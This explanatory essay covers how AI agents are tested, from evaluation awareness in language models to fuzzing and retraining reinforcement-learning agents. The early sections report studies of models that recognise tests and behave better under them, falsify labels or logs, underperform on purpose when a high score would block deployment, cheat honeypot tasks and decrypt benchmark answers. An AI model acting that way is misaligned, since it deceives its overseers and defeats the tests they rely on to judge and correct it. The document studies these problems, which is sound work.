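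In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model only which behaviour graders reward in certain settings. The model's test results would then improve while its aim stayed the same. They conclude that a good score on an alignment test would no longer distinguish aligned models from models that will behave badly elsewhere. The direct evidence is still preliminary. They cite an earlier experiment in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

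Apollo Research faced this difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and the testers had only three days.

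### Choosing tests that separate the aims

Repeating the data-label test would give a more precise figure than 0.17%, but a model that aims for accurate labels and one that expects a grader to check them should both score low. To distinguish them, a tester must first name the other aim that could explain the low score, then find a case in which the two models would act differently.

It helps to know how an agent was trained. Anyone who looks through the CoinRun training levels can notice that the coin never moves, while someone who has only the finished agent and similar levels may never consider the coin's position. Apollo Research argues that testing the final model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It wants outside assessors to examine the training run as well, including its environments, reward signals and intermediate checkpoints.

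The tester then changes whatever the rival aim depends on and keeps the rest of the task the same. The agent must still be able to do the task, or a failure may show only that the change confused it. Moving the coin was informative because the agent still jumped over obstacles and reached the end of the level.

Odds of 9 to 1 compare only the two aims that went into the calculation. If the driving agent stops at the empty junction, the tester has good reason to drop the theory about the cars ahead. But the agent may still be responding to the lit lamp's position at the top of the signal rather than its colour. To find out, the tester needs a junction where the signal hangs sideways.

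## When an agent recognises that it is being tested

A tester who turns a traffic signal on its side wants to learn how the agent would treat such a signal on a real road. The test can show this only if the agent acts in the test as it would in use. A driving agent can act differently on the road without any notion of a test, if its policy relies on a detail that only the simulator has, such as spotless lane markings. Language-model agents can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and can change their behaviour in response. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, even a perfect test record is no evidence of how it will behave for customers.

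The damage depends on how often recognition happens. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, and let $m$ stand for rates of misbehaviour:

$$m_{\text{test}} = r\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{unaware}}$$

The tester observes $m_{\text{test}}$, the rate of misbehaviour across all test runs, but wants $m_{\text{unaware}}$, the rate in runs where the agent doesn't recognise the test, because that is a better guide to ordinary use. If the agent recognises the test in a fraction $r$ of runs and, in the worst case, never misbehaves in them, then $m_{\text{unaware}} = m_{\text{test}}/(1-r)$.

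GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, but it also wrote in 41–51% of samples that it was in a test, according to Apollo Research. If Astra recognised the data-label test in 51% of runs, its falsification rate in the other runs would be at most 0.35%, which is still low. But if it recognised the test in 99% of runs and usually left this out of its text, that rate could be as high as 17%. In October 2026, Apollo lost confidence in a good result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but remarked on the test much more, at one point greeting the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

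### What the network represents and what the model writes

Studies of evaluation awareness separately measure whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether its text mentions a test, and whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the first two in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

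To find the internal distinction, they wrote 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. They subtracted the activations $a$ for the second prompt from those for the first and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right]$$

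The resulting probe is a direction in the network's activations. A new prompt scores high if its activations point towards "user" and low if they point towards "test". The team tried the probe on real user conversations and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random conversation higher than a random benchmark prompt, which would be 0.5 for guessing. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, but at some other layers it was below 0.5.

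The models' text revealed much less. The team collected 3,000 responses from each model to MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0.

The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the judge's scores on individual prompts, below 0.19 at every layer. This is partly because few responses mention a test. If 5% do, even a probe that ranked all of them correctly would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. But in four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best from random directions. A transcript that does not mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the network does not represent one.

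Researchers also disagree about what to count as a mention of being tested. In the discussion of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a reader was much less worried by a model that suspects a user of probing its limits and refuses than by one that behaves well because it recognises an audit.

### Where in training recognition appears

It would be natural to blame reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for satisfying graders. The Olmo 3 models allow a check, because their developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it from pairs of better and worse answers. The final reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has also gone through reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues counted the responses with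 any sign of awareness at each stage:

| Stage | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Probes could already separate tests from conversations in the base models, so reinforcement learning cannot have created this distinction. The probes did better after supervised fine-tuning and about equally well after later training. The direction they found also changed little after supervised fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the directions from the three stages after the base model had a similarity of at least 0.998 to one another, but only 0.72 (in the smaller model) and 0.83 (in the larger) to the base model's.

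In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by having 37 open models classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. Within a model family, training to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. The best model scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819, and 13 of the 37 did not clearly beat guessing.

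Reinforcement learning may still make a model use the distinction more. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as a hidden grader. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming overall rose on both kinds of test.

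Metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training, but it did not increase when they said instead that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

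The Olmo and o3 results fit together if earlier training supplies the distinction and reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that uses it. But they come from different models and measures, and the Olmo study covers only one model family.

### A test, or only the format of one

A model can correctly sort test prompts from ordinary ones without recognising that it is being tested. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice options and formal wording, which ordinary users seldom use. Nayan and colleagues separated format from context by using 5,733 prompts in which benchmark-style and casual wording each appeared in both test and ordinary contexts.

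Several apparently capable models failed on the crossed prompts. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights fell from an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, and a Llama 3.1 model fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both labelled almost anything in benchmark format as a test, so they scored above 0.9 on benchmark-style prompts that were tests and near zero on those from ordinary use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622 on the crossed prompts.

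Probes of the models' activations kept an AUROC above 0.98 even on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own classifications below chance. When Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of awareness across models, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. A single "awareness score" would therefore leave out most of what a tester needs to know.

Larger models seem to depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the two largest, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, about 60% did, and another 35% or so involved inferring the prompt's purpose or recalling a known benchmark.

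The reasons a model writes for its classification may not be the real ones, so the researchers also estimated how much each input token contributed to the classification. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. All these models are small by current standards, so removing multiple-choice formatting from a test might stop them from recognising it but make little difference to a frontier model.

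### Which way the score moves

The usual worry is that a model that recognises a test will look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong writer peralice (2026), reports results consistent with this. The test used a honeypot, a task that offers the agent a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

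Other results point the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six succeeded less often in the safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

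This may help to explain the Fable result, because the added line both announced a test and revealed what the benchmark measured. An agent that wrongly believes a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in deployment.

Experiments that add a sentence to a prompt also need a control sentence. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and on average the models complied 18.0% of the time. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The first drop may therefore not be an effect of recognising a test. Perhaps either sentence made the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

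Recognition and behaviour can also change together without revealing which caused which. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 training checkpoint with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
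| Underperforming because a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The first row may show a success for safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In the second row, more metagaming accompanied worse behaviour.

Anthropic tries to include the effect on behaviour in its measure of awareness. A judge reviews evidence from inside the network and gives a transcript 6 or more out of 10 if the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how large the changes in behaviour are or whether they make the model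 look better or worse. This is a strong objection, because a model that ignores a warning it believes is fake could score as high as one that becomes more careful because it recognises the test.

If an agent recognises that it is taking a capability test, its score can become invalid. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

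### Suppressing recognition inside the network

A tester with access to the activations can try to run the same test with and without recognition:

1. Find a direction that separates "test" from "user", as Heidari and colleagues did.
2. Run the safety test normally and count how often the agent misbehaves.
3. Run it again while adding the "user" direction to the activations, which researchers call steering.
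4. Run it once more with random directions of the same size, to see what disturbance alone does.

Suppose the agent falsifies logs in 2% of normal runs, 3% with random directions and 12% with the "user" direction. Then some of its good behaviour depended on whatever the direction encodes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described such a pattern in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), in which removing awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made that behaviour less common.

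The 12% is not an estimate of how often the agent would falsify logs in use, because customers will get the unsteered network and the tester chose how hard to steer. Heidari and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-32B too strongly could produce empty responses. The steered direction may also represent more than the recognition of a test. If the network associates evaluators with strict rules, suppressing "evaluator" might make the agent less cautious in general. Misbehaviour would then rise under steering even if the unsteered agent would be as cautious with real users as it is in tests.

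If misbehaviour does not rise, the agent may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have missed the relevant representation. Steering towards "test" raised the judge's awareness score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 0.2 in the larger Olmo 3 Think. Heidari and colleagues changed only one direction at one layer at a time. Information can survive such an edit if it is spread across the network, as in the Sokoban network, which represented box directions in 20 channels.

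Singh and Chaudhary measured how often they could suppress test recognition on 200 prompts that their models had confidently labelled as tests. Steering alone changed the label to ordinary use 27.0% of the time on average. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording did so 48.2% of the time, and combining the two did so 70.6% of the time. They did not measure whether changing a label also changed the model's behaviour.

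In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to rule out with ordinary tests before release.

Testers can also make the test harder to recognise without changing the network. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which the new model continues from the openings of real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. This avoids the artificial scenarios that make many tests easy to recognise. But the method starts from situations that users have already created, and these may rarely include a chance to falsify safety records or disable a monitor.

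## Searching for failures without knowing how the agent decides

Real conversations rarely give an agent a chance to falsify safety records, and a well-trained walking robot rarely starts in a position that makes it fall. A tester who could read the agent's rules might look for one that handles such cases badly. Without readable rules, the tester has to run the agent on many cases, chosen at random or by guessing where it is likely to fail.

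### What a clean random test rules out

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The chance that $n$ independent episodes all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If a failure rate would make a clean result less than 5% likely, testers usually treat that rate as ruled out. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

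The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent may still fail 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a company that makes 10,000 drives a day would have 30 failures a day. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles, or about 300 million by the formula above. Random testing can be impractical even in simulation. They trained five simulated humanoids to stay on their feet, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for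 a 95% chance of producing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

The bound also assumes that each kind of situation is as common in the test as in use. Suppose a driving agent fails only on wet roads at night, in 5% of such drives. If these make up 1% of the simulated drives, the agent has about a 61% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a failure. If it does, the tester will conclude that it fails at most 0.3% of the time. But if 20% of customers' drives are on wet roads at night, it will fail in 1% of all their drives. More runs in the same simulator would only give a more precise failure rate for the simulator's mix of conditions. The assumption also fails for a language-model agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if every test prompt comes from a real conversation.

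### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The finished humanoid falls too rarely for anyone to learn much from its falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of its earlier versions, which fell far more often:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting condition.
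3. Draw a batch of random starting conditions and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new batches until the agent fails.

This adversarial search cut the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for an agent driving a simulated car. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

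Because the search picks difficult cases on purpose, the agent fails in it far more often than it would in ordinary episodes. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, $p_X(x)$ is how often starting condition $x$ normally occurs, and $q(x)$ is how often the search picks it. If the search picks a posture ten times as often as it normally occurs, each fall from that posture counts as a tenth of a fall. For the humanoid, 15,000 guided episodes gave an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000 for the same accuracy. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous posture as safe, the search seldom tries it and the estimate will often be too low.

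Without knowing how the agent decides, the tester has to assume that earlier versions failed in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and it held well enough in their two environments, but it can be partly wrong. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,547 starting conditions from the training log of a car-parking agent and ran the finished agent on them. The finished agent succeeded in 71 of the cases logged as failures, more than half of them. It also failed in 20 cases logged as successes, which were about 30% of its failures. A predictor that treats the logged outcomes as the finished agent's will direct the tester towards many failures that no longer occur and away from some new ones.

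DREAMTEST tries to extract more information from the log by training a network on whole episodes. The network learns to predict the next observation, the agent's next action and whether the episode is about to end in failure. For each candidate case, it then uses these predictions to generate episodes without running the simulator. With the same number of real simulator runs, the best versions found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest earlier method on parking, humanoid and self-driving tasks, respectively. But the network still learns the agent's behavior from episodes recorded while that behavior was changing.

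### How a fuzzer searches

Fuzzing means running a system on very many generated inputs to find failures. For an agent, the input is usually the starting state of an episode. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one of the best-known fuzzers for agents. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe its basic loop:

1. Generate a pool of random starting states, called seeds. Run the agent from each seed and from a slightly altered copy, and record how much the total reward differs.
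2. Pick a seed from the pool, favouring those where the small alteration made a large difference.
3. Mutate the seed by making a small random change.
4. Run the agent from the mutated state.
5. Judge the run with a test oracle, and save the starting state if the agent failed.
6. If the agent succeeded but earned less reward than it did from the original seed, keep the mutated state in the pool.
7. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

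Suppose the MountainCar agent needs 150 steps to reach the hilltop from one starting position and 170 from another slightly to the right. The fuzzer keeps the second position because its reward is lower, then mutates it. A later mutation may produce a position from which the agent can't reach the hilltop within the 200-step limit. The fuzzer can thus search for failures by following the falling reward, without any information about why the agent is getting slower.

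### Fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz, four other fuzzers and plain random testing on the three agents whose failure rates they had measured. Of the other fuzzers, CureFuzz prioritises situations it has not yet encountered, QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour, SeqDivFuzz abandons runs that resemble earlier ones, and G-Model generates starting states with a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators. The researchers ran each method for 12 hours per agent, averaged the results over five repeats, and grouped the crashes by behaviour.

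| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker groups | CARLA groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

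Random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers on MountainCar and on BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot. Speed explains much of this. On the robot, random testing completed about 445,000 episodes, while SeqDivFuzz completed about 7,400 because it spent so much time comparing runs. But the guidance in G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also made the search less effective on the robot, where all three found fewer crashes per episode than random testing did.

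Guidance helped more in the CARLA driving simulator, where episodes are so slow that each method completed only about 2,000. About 15% of MDPFuzz's drives ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of the random ones. But the results varied a lot between repeats, and the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55% of its average.

The crash counts also exaggerate how much a fuzzer has discovered, because Kang and colleagues count two crashes separately if they differ at all in their starting state or path. MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many CARLA crashes as random testing, but its crashes formed only two groups, compared with about six for random testing. Examples from the robot suggest that the groups are meaningful, since in one it fell forwards after losing its footing at low speed and in another it fell backwards. The fuzzers also found crashes from almost entirely different seeds,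 so a tester who used only one fuzzer would have missed most of what the others found.

### When reward is a poor guide

Most of these fuzzers rely on the reward to detect when they are getting closer to a failure. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) examined this in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by counting how many tests each method needed to find a first failure in four agents that failed in fewer than 1% of random cases. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, random testing needed 492 tests on average and MDPFuzz needed 2,341. Every successful run in this task earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which successes came closer to failure. In Mountain Car, by contrast, slow successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed 96 tests while random testing needed 2,177.

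Reward can also mislead a search for failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that ignores stop signs. The car may arrive sooner and so earn more reward, and a search for low rewards would move away from the fault.

Lin and colleagues propose using what people know about the task instead. The tester names the most difficult starting conditions, such as a pole that is already tilting fast, and the method tests those first and spreads the remaining tests evenly. It found the first failure in the pole-balancing agent after 63 tests, and on all four tasks it needed fewer than half as many tests as random testing.

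Knowing which tasks are difficult is still different from knowing how the agent decides. The Mountain Car agent failed mostly around position −0.3, although the researchers had expected it to have most trouble when it started at rest near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5. In other agents they found isolated failures far from the conditions they had expected to be difficult, and only the evenly spread tests could catch these. Concentrating tests on promising areas can also leave failures undiscovered. QDFuzz missed a whole region of them in the pole-balancing agent, and giving it more tests hardly helped.

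### Coverage without lines of code

Code coverage cannot show which behaviour of a trained network is still untested, because a single input can reach 100% coverage. Researchers have proposed substitutes but have not agreed on which to use.

The original MDPFuzz measures coverage by how unfamiliar a run looks. It fits two statistical models to the states visited so far, $f$ for single states and $g$ for pairs of consecutive states, and uses them to score each new sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

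$$\text{score} = f(s_0)\times\frac{g(s_0, s_1)}{f(s_0)}\times\frac{g(s_1, s_2)}{f(s_1)}\times\cdots$$

Each fraction reflects how often earlier tests made the same move from one state to the next. If the product is low, the run is unfamiliar, and the fuzzer keeps the run's starting state even if the reward did not fall.

Mazouni and colleagues checked whether coverage helps. In the original code for one of the four tasks, they found a bug that filled the pool with the states where episodes ended instead of those where they began. Coverage seemed to help on that task until they fixed the bug, after which a version of the fuzzer without coverage found more failures. They then rewrote the fuzzer from scratch and tried it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. The version without coverage did at least as well on all seven, and found 33% more failures in CARLA. Calculating coverage also more than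 doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

The researchers tried other settings and found none that justified the extra work. They recommend against using MDPFuzz's coverage model, but caution that more research is needed before extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of this study.

Even if a measure based on visited states found more failures, it could still fail to show how the agent decides. At a busy junction, an agent that stops for red lights passes through the same states as one that stops for the cars ahead, so a tester could cover every state that occurs at busy junctions and still not know which agent they were testing.

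Zolfagharian and colleagues come closer to the agent's own view of a situation by grouping states according to its action values. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong together if, for every action $a$,

$$\left\lceil \frac{Q(s_1,a)}{d} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{Q(s_2,a)}{d} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $d$ sets how coarse the groups are. The researchers use the groups to train a model that predicts which episodes will fail. On two simple tasks, a search guided by this model found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes.

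The groups give weaker grounds for assuming that one tested state represents the others in its group. With $d = 1$, a state where "left" is worth 4.9 and "right" 3.1 falls in the same group as a state where they are worth 4.1 and 4.0, although the agent clearly prefers left in the first and is almost undecided in the second. A smaller $d$ separates these two states, but it cannot separate states whose values are equal for different reasons, such as when turning left is shorter in one state and safer in the other.

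### Bad agent or impossible task?

A fuzzer needs an oracle to judge thousands of runs automatically. Detecting that a robot has fallen is easy, but mutation can produce starting states from which no robot could stay upright. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeds in the same case. Betten and colleagues extend the idea to a set of policies and give each test a difficulty score. The score is the share of policies that fail, so a test that 12 of 15 policies fail scores 0.8. If all the policies fail, the test scores zero and is discarded because it may be impossible.

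Betten and colleagues applied this filter to failures that MDPFuzz had generated in simplified versions of four Atari games. At least one of 15 strong policies succeeded in 89% of the Seaquest cases, but in only 38% of the Space Invaders cases. In the other 62% of the Space Invaders cases, the tester has no evidence that the agent did anything wrong. The researchers suspect that many of these cases are unsolvable.

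The filter can also discard real faults. Policies trained with the same algorithm in the same simulator may share a weakness, and they will all fail a case that exposes it, which makes the case look impossible. Failure by every policy therefore doesn't show that the task was impossible, although success by another policy is good evidence that it was possible.

Comparing policies also shows how specific a failure is to one agent. When MDPFuzz found a case where one Breakout policy failed, on average only about 24% of the other strong policies failed on it too. In Space Invaders the figure was about 88%, perhaps because so many of the cases were impossible. A list of one Breakout agent's failures is therefore unlikely to describe a second agent well.

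Judging whether a successful agent could have done better is harder still. The challengers that He and colleagues trained on agents' test records found an average of 2,518 starting states per environment from which they earned more reward than the original agent, but by default any advantage counts, however small. In MountainCar, the challengers needed about 128 steps on average, compared with about 130 for the original agent. The 3,752 starting states flagged in that environment fell into three or four patterns of behaviour.

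Random events make such comparisons less certain. When He and colleagues added gusts of wind to a simulated hopping robot, they ran both agents five times from each starting state and counted only statistically significant differences. They flagged 88 states in two hours, compared with 1,739 in the same time without wind, although part of the drop comes from the extra runs each state required.

### What a failure proves, and what an empty search proves

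A confirmed failure proves that the tested version of the agent fails from a particular starting state under particular random events. One such failure refutes a claim that the agent never fails, but it does not show how often the agent fails. For example, MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes in a robot that had fallen in only 1.6% of random cases.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the fuzzer chose its cases instead of sampling them from ordinary conditions. If the same search had found failures in similar agents within a few dozen episodes, a thousand episodes without a failure would be encouraging, provided this agent's failures resembled theirs. Without such a record, even a very long search can mean little. Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on their Mountain Car agent, which had failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests. In 19 of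 these searches, G-Model completed 100,000 tests without finding a failure.

A guided search is therefore best run alongside a random test, which at least supports a bound on the failure rate. Without a formal proof, neither method can rule out failures in untested cases.

### Using failures whose cause is unknown

When ordinary software crashes, a programmer can usually trace the crash to a line of code, find which other inputs reach that line, and fix it. After a failed CARLA drive, the developer has 66 numbers describing the starting conditions and a recording of what happened. The developer could change one number at a time to see which matter, but that takes at least 66 more drives. If the failure depends on a combination of two numbers, there are 2,145 pairs to try. Zolfagharian and colleagues instead use the failures they find to extract rules describing the conditions under which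 the agent fails. These rules can help an operator avoid those conditions, but they describe only the failures already found, and the agent may have others with the same cause.

Developers can also use recorded failures to train a monitor that warns of new ones. Kang and colleagues recorded the two-legged robot's observations and actions during the last 25 steps before each crash, and during 25-step stretches of successful runs. They then trained a network to tell the two kinds of stretches apart, using crashes from one fuzzer, and tested it on crashes from each of the six methods. Its accuracy was between 93% and 100% in every combination, and it usually raised a false alarm on less than 1% of the normal stretches. The robot's crashes are therefore similar enough across fuzzers that a monitor trained on crashes from one can recognize those found by the others.

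This is impressive for a method that needs no access to the policy, but the test was easier than real use. A robot 25 steps from the end of a fall may already be toppling, so the result does not show that the alarm would come in time. False alarms also accumulate, because a successful run of 300 steps contains 12 stretches of 25. If each stretch has a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, a common figure in the study, and errors are independent, about 2.8% of successful runs would set off the alarm. The robot falls in only 1.6% of random runs, so most alarms would be false.

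The most direct use of a failure is to train the agent further so that it no longer fails in that way. To do this, He and colleagues retrained their agents on the runs in which the challenger had done better. They then tested the retrained agents on the cases where the original agents had failed, and searched for new failures with the same fuzzer, CureFuzz.

| Agent | Failures found before retraining | Failures in the same cases afterwards | Failures in a new search |
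|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balances a pole) | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot (swings a jointed arm upwards) | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 252 | 6 | 105 |

All five agents improved, but rerunning the old failures made most of the repairs look more complete than they were. In Walker2D, retraining removed about 98% of the known failures, while the new search found only 58% fewer failures than the original search.

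A repair can also introduce failures that the fuzzer it was based on misses. After Kang and colleagues retrained their robot on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, made the robot do better against all six methods. The robot retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes failed 13 of 1,000 random cases, down from 16, but the original robot had passed 9 of those 13.

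A developer who knew why the robot fell could choose training cases that cover the whole fault and then test for that fault directly. Without knowing the cause, the developer can check a repair only by searching the new version for failures, which takes as much work as the first search did.

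## What a test result is worth after the agent is retrained

A developer who retrains a walking robot to stop one kind of fall has to search the new version for other kinds. But developers usually retrain an agent to raise its score, add a skill or adapt it to its users, rather than to repair it, and they would like earlier test results to carry over. How many carry over depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the training changed, and in which situations.

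### How fast preferred actions change

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured these changes in agents that play Atari games. Policy churn is their name for the rapid change in an agent's preferred actions from one training update to the next. For two versions of a policy, π and π′, they define the change in a single state $s$ as

$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

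$W$ is the amount of probability that moves between actions. If the old version goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the new version goes left with 0.6 and right with 0.4, then $W$ is 0.1. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, $W$ is 1 in states where its choice changes and 0 in all others, so the average of $W$ over many states is the share of states in which its choice changed.

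Many value-based agents keep an older copy of their network during training to make learning more stable. In one study, researchers gave both networks the same recorded game states when the copy was exactly one update behind, and counted how often their preferred actions differed. In a typical run of a deep Q-network, one update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The averages over 15 games were about 9% for DoubleDQN, a refined version of that network, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

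Each DoubleDQN update learns from only 32 recorded steps. Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times, so each update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states on average. Few specialists expected this much change. When researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it takes to change 10% of an agent's choices, the median answer was 1,000.

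Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. About 5% of preferred actions still changed with every update, even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal. In Pong runs without random exploratory moves, the churn eventually seemed to fade. The changes accumulated in Gravitar, but in Skiing, versions 100 updates apart differed only a little more than neighbouring versions, so many choices must have been switching back and forth.

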